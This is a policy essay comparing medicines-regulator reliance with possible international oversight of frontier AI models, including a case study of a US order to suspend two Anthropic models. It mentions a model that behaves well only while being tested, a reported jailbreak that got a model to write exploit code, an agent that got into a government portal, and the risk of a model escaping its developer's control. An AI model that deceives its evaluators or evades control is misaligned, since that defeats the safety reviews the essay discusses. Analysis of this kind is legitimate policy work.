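The first result is alarming only if harm crosses borders. If a dangerous model harms people only in the countries that approved it, one country in ten suffers on average. A single shared regulator with the same error rate would produce the same average, but it would expose all ten countries 10% of the time and none otherwise. Separate regulators spread the risk, which is an advantage if a country can learn from its neighbour's bad experience.

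When harm can cross borders, one country's wrong approval can expose people in every country. The chance of at least one wrong approval is 10% with a shared regulator and 65% with ten separate ones. The clearest example is a model with published weights, which people in the nine countries that rejected it can download from the one that approved it. A model that stays on the developer's servers can also cause harm across borders if a customer in the approving country uses it to attack computers in the others.

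The developer's home regulator can reduce the danger if it can block a release everywhere. A dangerous model then needs that regulator's approval before it can come out anywhere, so the chance that it does falls to 10%. The other nine regulators can keep it off their own markets, but they can't do much about harm from abroad.

Real regulators are also unlikely to make their mistakes independently. Suppose all ten reach the same verdict half the time, because they relied on the same evidence, and decide independently the other half. The table compares this case with fully independent decisions and with verdicts that are always the same.

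| Outcome | Independent verdicts | Same verdict half the time | Always the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one approves a dangerous model | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| All ten approve a dangerous model | almost 0% | 5% | 10% |
| All ten approve a safe model | 35% | 62% | 90% |

As the regulators' errors become more correlated, fewer dangerous models get approval from any regulator, and more safe models get approval from all ten. But a dangerous model that one regulator approves is more likely to be approved in all ten countries. If the ten regulators always reached the same verdict, they would protect people no better than one regulator and cost ten times as much.

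The drug evidence suggests that different regulators' reviews are correlated to a considerable degree. Brennan reports that Kashoki and colleagues saw a "remarkable similarity" in the scientific issues that the FDA and the EMA raised about the same applications, most of which rested on much the same trials. AI regulators' reviews might easily be more alike, since the regulators could all end up reading the developer's own test results and running the same few public tests. A model that behaves well only during testing could then pass all their reviews in the same way. A country that wants its review to check the others' work would do better to run tests that the others don't, and perhaps to look for different dangers.

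### National rules in December 2026

Of the countries and states described here, only China currently requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model.

The United Kingdom has an AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, but no law specific to them. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that common international principles, which he hopes to agree through the G20 in 2027, should come before further national legislation. The government has set no timetable for a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham acknowledged that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would allow some additional requirements, doesn't fully deal with AI. In September a parliamentary committee on human rights had asked for a comprehensive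 AI law, and the government's reply on 20 November stressed the role of existing specialist regulators. These regulators can act if a company breaks data protection or consumer law, for example, but none has a specific power to hold back a frontier model because it failed a safety test.

China's Cyberspace Administration can block the launch of a public-facing AI service by refusing it a permit. The security assessment for the permit mainly tests whether the service produces content that the authorities forbid, so another government can learn little from a Chinese permit about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

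South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks, and to send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation. But developers don't need the ministry's permission to release a model, so the ministry can generally intervene only after finding a violation.

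American states have been writing their own laws while the federal government relies mainly on voluntary measures and opposes much state regulation. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, says Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. It covers developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They have to publish a safety framework describing how they will assess and reduce severe risks. They also have to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply, according to the text published by the California Legislature, but no state official can use the law to block a release.

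In 2024, California legislators passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no such provision in any of the newer state bills it examined for *Toward a Federal Framework*. On 16 November 2026, however, Newsom's administration published a report proposing that state officials be able to halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and that a court review the order afterwards. The recommendation isn't binding and needs legislation, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A proposed ballot initiative went further. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, it would let a commission issue emergency orders and, in limited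 circumstances, delay an increase in a model's capabilities.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same size criteria as California's law. Like that law, it requires safety frameworks and incident reports but doesn't give anyone the power to block a release. From 2028, Illinois will also require annual audits by independent bodies. An auditor may find that a company has ignored its own safety framework, but the company doesn't need a favourable audit to release a model.

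These state laws overlap enough that a developer could probably meet most of their requirements with one set of procedures, but they still differ in ways that take lawyers' time. Illinois requires outside audits, while California only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. California protects employees who report dangers, but New York's legislators removed that protection from their bill. If states in one country, lobbied by the same companies, can't settle on one set of rules, countries with different legal systems will find it harder.

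The choice of threshold also decides which models the laws cover. In May 2026 Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. The EU's AI Act sets its upper threshold at 10^25, so it would cover all of them, while a threshold of 10^26 would cover only three. These counts are probably too low, since developers often keep their computing figures secret.

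### Does the strictest large market set the rule?

Separate rules might matter less if developers followed the strictest ones everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", after the city where the European Union makes many of its laws. A company that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to change its product to meet that market's rules. If making one version is cheaper than making two, it sells the changed version everywhere, and people in other countries benefit from a law their own governments never passed.

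Frontier AI laws have become more alike. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found four requirements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, an assessment of risks and measures to reduce them. But CSIS doubts that these requirements spread from Europe. President Biden's 2023 executive order had already set a computing threshold that influenced both American state bills and the EU's negotiators. Afterwards, many of the same companies, academics and campaigners took part in the American and European debates. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed and then chaired a group drafting the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Governments learned from the same people at about the same time, which can make laws similar without pressure from a large market.

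Developers can also stay away from a strict market. In 2024, Meta kept Llama models that could process images out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. There is more data on medicines. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) reports that between 2013 and 2023, 185 new drugs received approval only from the FDA and 42 only from the EMA. Refusals explain very little of the gap, at least for rare diseases. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) examined 814 FDA approvals of rare-disease drugs from 2011 to 2023. By the end of 2023, 271 had no European authorisation for the same use, but the EMA had refused only nine of them. After also excluding withdrawals, suspensions and later approvals, 202 remained. The paper concludes that in most of these cases the company had never applied, perhaps because it didn't expect to earn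 enough in Europe.

Regulation may still be partly responsible. A company that expects a refusal, or a request for another expensive trial, may decide not to apply, and nobody will record a refusal. Small and medium-sized companies were less likely than large ones to get European authorisation, which might reflect either the cost of applying or weaker sales prospects. An AI developer would face a similar choice about each country, although offering a model over the internet in another country would usually cost much less than starting to sell a drug there.

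A strict rule is more likely to spread if a company can't apply it in one country only. A developer can add a label or block certain requests for users in one country without changing what other users get. It can't easily do that with a rule about how it trains a model or guards its weights, because it usually trains one model for all its markets. Sometimes a technical limit forces a company to apply a restriction everywhere. Anthropic, for example, had to switch off two models for everybody because it couldn't tell which users were foreign.

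One country's approval requirement would probably have only some of its effects abroad. Once a developer has done the tests that a strict regulator demands, other governments can ask to see the results. The regulator's decision is much easier to confine to one market. A developer waiting for permission in Europe can sell its model in Brazil in the meantime. Brazilians might benefit from safeguards that the developer had already added for Europe, but a European refusal wouldn't keep the model out of Brazil.

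## Relying on another country's regulator: the record in medicines

Few medicines regulators have the staff to review every new drug from scratch, and some of those that do still choose to rely on another regulator's work. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, encourages this. Its Good Reliance Practices guidelines (WHO, 2021) contain the definitions most regulators now use.

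Under reliance, a regulator gives significant weight to a foreign regulator's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision, even if that assessment contains a mistake.

Recognition means accepting another regulator's decision without further assessment, and it usually requires a law that allows it. It can be one-way, as in Mexico, which recognises approvals from certain foreign regulators without asking them to recognise its own. Mutual recognition, which EU countries practise among themselves, generally requires a binding agreement, and governments must show that their systems are equivalent before they sign.

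WHO treats recognition as a more formal kind of reliance, so the local regulator is still responsible for a drug it hasn't examined. Under mutual recognition it also has less freedom to refuse, because its government has promised to accept the other regulator's decisions. None of these arrangements makes the reference regulator, the one whose work others use, accountable to patients abroad. If a drug approved in the United States harms people in Kenya, they will have to complain to Kenya's regulator.

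The amount of checking a relying regulator does varies. At a minimum, it must check that the product is the same one the reference regulator assessed, with the same ingredients, strength and manufacturing process. It may also check whether the original conclusions hold locally, since a drug may spoil in a hotter climate or interact with medicines that local patients often take. A more cautious regulator re-examines some of the data alongside the reference regulator's report.

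Relying on another regulator's decision is much easier with its full assessment report. Skerritt, Mayer and Francer (2025), in *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*, explain that regulators rely mainly on the EMA, although the FDA often approves drugs first. Unredacted FDA reports are hard to obtain, and few of Japan's reports are available in translation. Two of the three authors work for the drug company Eli Lilly, which would benefit from faster approvals, but their point about access is practical.

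### How the WHO decides whom to trust

For years, international buyers of medicines used the term "stringent regulatory authority" for a regulator they could trust. Regulators qualified largely if they had belonged to, or had formal ties with, an international body that harmonises drug rules. Such ties were at best a rough guide to quality, and the definition left out good regulators that had never joined.

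The WHO is replacing the term with "WHO Listed Authority", a status that regulators must earn through an evaluation. WHO (2021) set out the method in a policy, and a later draft extends it to medical devices. The government requests the evaluation, and the WHO then scores the regulatory system from level one, where only some elements exist, to level four, where the system performs at an advanced level and keeps improving. A candidate needs level three overall, meaning a stable and well-functioning system, and must meet the level-four requirements for each function it wants listed.

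A second evaluation covers how the regulator performs in practice, including whether it follows international standards consistently. An advisory committee reviews the findings and recommends whether to list the regulator. The listing specifies product types and functions, so a regulator might be listed for approving vaccines but not for inspecting factories. The first listing lasts five years. A renewed listing has no end date, but the WHO continues to monitor the regulator. Any change that raises enough concern should trigger a new evaluation, and the WHO can remove a regulator from the list and publish its reasons.

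In August 2025, the WHO added the regulators of Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, bringing its list to 39 agencies (WHO, 2025). The WHO is also extending the system to medical devices. *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports an interim list of 12 regulators that may gain full status once the WHO has evaluated them.

The list doesn't oblige anyone to rely on the regulators it names, and whoever uses it is responsible for that decision. It mainly saves a small regulator from investigating dozens of foreign ones. Many need that help, since WHO estimated in 2025 that two-thirds of national regulators had not reached level three.

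### The UK's International Recognition Procedure

In January 2024, after leaving the EU's medicines system, the UK introduced a procedure for using foreign approvals. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs it, and its guidance, *International Recognition Procedure*, sets out the rules. The MHRA does its own targeted assessment and can reject an application, so the procedure is closer to reliance than to recognition as the WHO defines them.

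A company can apply in the UK once the same product has approval from a regulator in Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the United States or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). That regulator must have done a full review itself, so a company can't use, for example, the approvals Singapore gives some drugs by verifying another regulator's assessment. Emergency approvals don't qualify either, but conditional ones do.

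The company first fills in a form that determines which of two routes it will take. If the drug has a new active substance, it has to send the form at least six weeks before applying. The application itself includes:

- the full data file that the reference regulator reviewed, with the company's answers to its questions
- proof of the approval and every version of the reference regulator's assessment report
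- the product information that the reference regulator approved
- a list of differences between the file approved abroad and the one sent to the MHRA
- a statement of whether any other reference regulator has refused the product, or whether the company has withdrawn it, with the reasons

The supplementary guidance to MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* requires the assessment reports to be complete, in English and unredacted except for personal information. The company has to obtain them, because the reference regulator has no duty to send anything.

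| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the foreign approval | Up to 2 years | Up to 10 years, or more in exceptional cases |
| Products | Those that meet none of the criteria for Route B | Includes first-in-class drugs, gene and cell therapies, conditional approvals and drugs whose main trials had no comparison group |
| Time limit | 60 days | 110 days |
| Pause for the company's answers | None | Up to 60 days |
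| If major objections remain | May move to Route B | Moves to the 210-day national timetable |
| Median time, April to June 2026 | 57 days | 104 days |
| Median time, September 2026 | 60 days | 109 days |

The MHRA may refuse approval if it finds the evidence not robust enough, whatever the reference regulator concluded. On Route B it can consult its expert advisers, the Commission on Human Medicines, and must do so if major objections remain at the end of the 110 days.

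Route A is mostly for fairly familiar products, and the MHRA takes longer over those that are new or have weaker evidence. Skerritt and colleagues would like the MHRA to reduce the exclusions from Route A so that more new drugs could get a decision in 60 days. But competent regulators are probably most likely to disagree about those drugs. The FDA and the EMA disagreed about aducanumab, for example, which had only accelerated approval in the United States.

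### How much time the UK saves

The median times in the table come from MHRA's *Quarter 1 2026-27* (2026) and MHRA's September figures (2026). The agency met its deadlines for every recognition application it decided in September, and for 96% of those decided since April. Applications based on European approvals seem to go especially smoothly. Medicines UK, which represents makers of generic drugs, says 85% of these applications finish in under three months, according to Pharmacy Business. Citeline's *UK's International Recognition Procedure* reports that the head of the procedure said companies using another reference regulator might wait longer.

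The time saved is large for drugs with known active substances, whose median national review took 200 days in September. The saving is less clear for new substances. Their median national review took 162 days between April and June but only 86 in September, which was faster than Route B. Such a large change suggests that each median is based on only a few drugs.

For *A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure*, Wang, Zhang and Uddin obtained the MHRA's records through a freedom of information request. By 1 May 2025 the agency had decided 456 applications, of which only 25 were for new active substances, 11 on Route A and 14 on Route B. Reviews of the 14 on Route B took 184 days on average, far longer than the medians the MHRA reports for 2026, which cover all Route B applications. The pause while a company answers questions and the 14 days allowed for checking that an application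 is complete may explain part of the difference.

The UK relied on European approvals for 11 of those 14 drugs, FDA approvals for two and a Canadian approval for one. The three drugs that relied on FDA or Canadian approvals reached the UK before the EU had approved them. The other 11 were available in the EU first, as expected, since the UK was waiting for a European decision.

These times exclude the reference regulator's own review and any months a company waits before applying in the UK. Reliance shortens only the second review, and the relying country will always approve a medicine after the reference regulator does.

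### Mutual recognition of factory inspections

The EU and the United States have a mutual recognition agreement that covers inspections of drug factories but not drug approvals. Each side can use the other's inspection findings on whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice, which includes cleanliness, record-keeping and making every batch alike.

Even this took about two decades. The US and the EU signed an agreement in 1998, but the part on drug inspections never worked as planned, and they rewrote it in 2017. From 2014, FDA staff observed audits of national inspectorates in Europe, while European officials assessed the FDA. The FDA then accepted EU countries' inspectorates a few at a time, ending with Slovakia's in July 2019. Each side kept the right to carry out its own inspections.

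WHO warns that mutual recognition takes considerable time and resources because each side has to assess the other's system and find it equivalent. The EU and the United States had two of the world's best-resourced regulators and already followed similar manufacturing standards. Inspections are also easier to agree on than approvals, because an inspector compares a factory with a written standard rather than deciding how much risk patients should take. A country can start recognising another's decisions much sooner if, like the UK, it doesn't ask for the same in return.

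### Smaller regulators

Regulators in low- and middle-income countries can use the WHO's collaborative registration procedure for products that the WHO has evaluated itself, through a scheme called prequalification, and for medicines that a stringent regulator has approved. Participating regulators receive unredacted assessment and inspection reports only if the manufacturer agrees. They are then expected to decide within 90 days. Under the WHO's guidelines for medicines approved by stringent regulators, companies choose whether to allow this sharing (WHO, 2018).

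A version of the procedure covers diagnostic tests. According to WHO, 41 national regulators had joined it by late 2025, and countries had registered 38 products through it, taking 71 days on average. That is within the 90-day target, although the average doesn't show how long the same regulators would have taken without the reports.

Approval can take months even when a regulator relies on another's assessment. *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot* describes a trial in which several national regulators used an EMA assessment to approve a new use for one of AstraZeneca's cancer drugs. They received the EMA's final report, approval letter, and the questions and answers from its review. The target was eight months from submission to approval: a week for submission, 70 working days for the regulators to review the file and ask questions, 35 for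 the company to reply, 35 to review the replies and 35 to grant approval. The organisers considered this a significant reduction.

Better-resourced regulators rely on others too. Singapore's verification route, for drugs that other regulators have already approved, has a limit of 110 working days, or about five months. Singapore also has a shorter process for later changes to a drug's manufacture or label if one of its reference regulators has accepted identical changes. WHO recommends continuing to rely on the same regulator after approval. Otherwise the two countries may accept different changes and end up with different products, and the original assessment would no longer apply.

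### When the reference regulator changes

A country that relies on a foreign regulator does not control that regulator's budget or leadership. In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, close to a fifth of the agency's 2022 staff. The department said the cuts would spare drug reviewers and inspectors. That month Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's division for vaccines and other biological products, resigned under pressure after disputes with the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., over vaccine safety.

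The UK kept accepting American approvals through more than a year of upheaval in Washington. When the MHRA revised its guidance, *International Recognition Procedure* (2026), on 14 July 2026, it added sections on scope and on checking applications and kept the United States among the accepted countries. This doesn't show that the MHRA had examined the FDA's recent reviews and found them as good as before.

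The MHRA could respond to a weaker FDA without removing it from the list. It sees the full assessment reports, so it might notice if they became less detailed or left out difficult questions, and it could then raise more objections or refuse individual drugs. A regulator that accepted American decisions automatically would have fewer ways to notice a decline. It could only keep accepting every decision or stop accepting them altogether, and stopping would offend an ally and delay drugs for its own patients.

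The UK also has alternatives to the FDA. It accepts approvals from several other regulators, and of the 14 new drugs that Wang and colleagues examined on Route B, only two had come through the FDA. If the MHRA stopped accepting American approvals, companies could use European or Japanese ones. Some drugs would arrive later, and others might not arrive at all, because many drugs approved in the United States never get European approval. The MHRA could also review more drugs itself if it still had the staff.

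The WHO's listing system is another safeguard because a serious change at a listed regulator should lead to a new evaluation. But a regulator can lose experienced staff in a week, while the WHO has to gather evidence, consult its advisory committee and discuss the findings with the regulator before removing it from the list. In the meantime, relying countries have to judge for themselves whether to keep trusting the regulator.

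Changes at the reference regulator can also affect drugs already on sale, because a relying country may count on that regulator to keep looking for side effects that appear only after years of use. Under the UK's procedure, the MHRA still does some of this monitoring itself. Companies must send it safety data directly and tell it without delay if the reference regulator concludes, even provisionally, that a drug's risks outweigh its benefits.

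### Copied mistakes and lost skills

Critics of reliance worry that one regulator's mistake can spread to every country that follows it. In the earlier example of ten regulators, each wrongly approved 10% of dangerous products. If nine of them accepted the tenth's decisions, 10% of the dangerous products would reach all ten countries, because no other regulator would review them and be able to refuse approval, as Frances Kelsey did.

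Accepting approvals from several regulators can increase the risk of admitting a dangerous product, because a company can apply to all of them and needs only one approval. Suppose a country accepts approval from any one of seven regulators, and each independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly approving a given dangerous product. The chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. Real regulators' mistakes overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the country would still be accepting the most lenient decision each time.

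One solution is to require two approvals. In the same example, the chance that at least two of the seven approve the dangerous product is about 15%. Skerritt and colleagues report that New Zealand's planned recognition route will require two approvals, and criticise this because patients will have to wait for the slower of the two regulators.

The UK deals with the problem by requiring companies to declare refusals elsewhere. If its procedure had existed in late 2021, Biogen could have applied for approval of aducanumab on the basis of the FDA's accelerated approval. The application would have gone through Route B, and Biogen would have had to tell the MHRA that the EMA had recommended refusal and why. The MHRA would then have known the arguments for and against approval before deciding. The requirement helps only if another regulator has already reviewed the drug, which is less likely when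 every country relies on the same one.

The ban on using approvals that relied on another regulator's assessment also helps. Without it, five countries might appear to have examined the evidence for a drug when only one had. WHO recommends using the original assessment but allows exceptions.

Reliance could also erode a regulator's skills. Reviewers learn by working through difficult applications, and a regulator that stops doing full reviews may eventually be unable to recognise a poor foreign review. It may also find it harder to hire good scientists if the interesting work happens elsewhere.

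WHO replies that reliance should free staff for work that foreign regulators can't do for them, such as monitoring side effects in local patients and overseeing local factories. It also argues that inexperienced reviewers can learn from detailed foreign reports, staff exchanges and joint work. The EU and Switzerland both have procedures that let reviewers from poorer countries observe and take part in assessing medicines meant for use in those countries. The drug industry's international federation, whose members get their products to market sooner through reliance, makes a similar case. IFPMA (2025) argues that reliance improves regulators' decisions without undermining national sovereignty, since regulators can concentrate on their own public health priorities and still make the final decision.

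These replies depend on governments reinvesting the time they save. A finance ministry may prefer to cut the budget, and the WHO guidelines warn against adopting reliance to spend less on regulation. They also advise regulators to plan their funding before adopting reliance, since a regulator that damages its own finances may lose the expertise it needs to judge foreign regulators' work.

The MHRA has tried to protect its expertise by continuing to fully review many new drugs. It wants at least half of its evaluations of innovative treatments to go through the national route, according to Citeline's *‘At Least Half’ Of Novel Drug Filings To Take National Assessment Route*. These reviews give its staff regular practice on the hardest cases and make the UK useful to other countries as a reference regulator. A country with a handful of reviewers can't fully review as many drugs, but it could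 still fully review a few a year in the areas that matter most to its patients.

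## Relying on the United States for frontier AI

The UK can rely on the FDA because the FDA decides on each drug and writes down its reasons. No American regulator does the same for frontier AI. Federal agencies test some models before release, but developers don't normally need permission to release them. A country that wanted to rely on the United States in December 2026 could base its decision only on those test results, if it could get them, and on the fact that the government hadn't intervened.

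### What there is to rely on

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's own, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence.

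The scheme covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new funding.

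The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that developers submit voluntarily. Its work comes closest to an American assessment that a foreign regulator could use, but its budget is only $15 million, according to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't cover other frontier developers or provide for publishing the results.

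On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The auditors may produce useful evidence, but the accord is voluntary and sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks its promises.

### Proposals for binding law

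Several proposals would make some form of review compulsory. They differ mainly over who would test the models and who could stop a release.

Anthropic, which any such law would regulate, has put forward some of the most detailed plans. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as its model. Developers would have to submit any model above a computing threshold to a qualified outside tester, who would check for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

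Anthropic later gave members of Congress a draft bill that would make it quite difficult to block a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review developers regularly and report any imminent serious risk within 72 hours. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable risk of catastrophe in the near future. A catastrophe would mean more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, as a result of a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Whether deaths and damage abroad would count towards those totals matters a great deal to other countries.

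On 30 November Dario Amodei went further in a new essay with five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine every frontier model, and the government could block its release, its training or its internal use.
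- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block internal use would matter most to a country in Australia's position, because the agent that got into its Medicare portal was still in testing.

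Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of regulator in July. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees American brokerage firms under a federal agency's supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. Three days after he published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

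Third Way's memo recommends a mandatory review of models before release, by either CAISI or government-licensed private auditors. Sexton warns that an agency could be slow and open to White House interference, while auditors might be lenient with the developers who pay them. A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would use such auditors and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model, even during development. But Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model should reach the public.

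Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes a binding law more likely but far from certain. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says they will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat in favour, an override would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that the administration would veto anything Congress passed, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now work with Democrats.

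Congress could more easily fund CAISI through a spending bill that the president would find it hard to veto. Other countries may therefore have a much better American testing body within the next two years, but still no American approval to rely on.

### The argument for deferring to Washington

Suppose the United States did create a regulator with the power to refuse a model. Other governments would have good reason to defer to it if four things were true:

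- The regulator has better access to frontier models, and more skilled testers, than other governments have.
- Its decisions take account of risks to foreigners as well as to Americans.
- The US government doesn't use those decisions for other ends, such as gaining a trade advantage or punishing a company.
- Relying countries see enough of the evidence to notice mistakes.

The American government's handling of two Anthropic models in June 2026 gives some evidence on all four.

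### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked most cybersecurity work, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a small group of trusted organisations. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the release several times and that officials hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

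On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Officials spent hours the next day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source says officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat.

That afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It prohibited the company from giving any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees, access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick cited laws on exports that could help an adversary's military intelligence, but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic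 couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

The government's supporters blamed Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A senior official told Fox Business that the company hadn't taken the government's concerns seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds another possible motive, concern about Chinese access to Mythos, which would have been a security risk in itself. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee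 that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

Anthropic thought the response was out of proportion. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities it exposed as minor and already known. The company argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It supported letting the government block unsafe models, but through a clear, transparent process set out in law. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything.

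Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including several of its own older models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings.

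The Commerce Department let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on how it would release future models. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the department reserved the right to bring the controls back.

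A country with its own AI regulator would also have lost the two models, because the United States could cut off access without anyone's consent. The episode is therefore better evidence of how an American regulator might behave than of the drawbacks of relying on one.

### Access and skill

The US government probably has better access to frontier models than any other government, and Anthropic has promised it more. Before releasing future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, the company will give designated agencies early access to the models and their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests.

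But there are competent testers outside the US government. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Fable 5's safeguards before release, and Amazon found the bypass after government testers had examined them. The Council on Foreign Relations article, written by three specialists, two of them former AI officials at US agencies, points out that companies still grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, and that the people who can do this kind of testing increasingly work for private companies. An American regulator with guaranteed access and a budget several times CAISI's would be much easier to trust on technical questions.

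### Whose risks count

American and foreign interests overlap when a model is dangerous to everyone. If the US government holds back a model that could shut down power grids, people in Portugal and Kenya are safer too, even if US officials didn't consider them.

The interests of the United States and the countries that rely on it diverge over when a model is safe enough to release and who should get it first. One official told Axios that models at least as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration so it could make sure the government's own security systems were ready. Under that standard, officials could clear a model once American agencies had fixed their software, even if Portuguese hospitals were still running the vulnerable versions.

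The June order treated foreigners mainly as a source of danger. At the G7 summit that month, the British government asked for an exemption and the Americans refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). When Anthropic got permission to restore Mythos 5, American organisations had priority, even though the programme for trusted users also had foreign members. Losing access had set back allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). American officials working with an American budget will usually put Americans first, so other countries shouldn't assume that those officials have considered their risks unless the law requires it.

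### Other ends

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the US military when the letter arrived. It had refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Sexton asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI the same way after a similar report about one of its models. A foreign government could not rule out that the order was retaliation, though nobody has shown that it was.

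A more innocent explanation is that officials wanted to stop a release quickly and export control was the only law at hand. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that this would explain why the order targeted foreigners even if the danger wasn't specific to them, and notes that Americans lost the models too. The explanation seems plausible, but it means a foreign government had to guess why an order had cut off its citizens.

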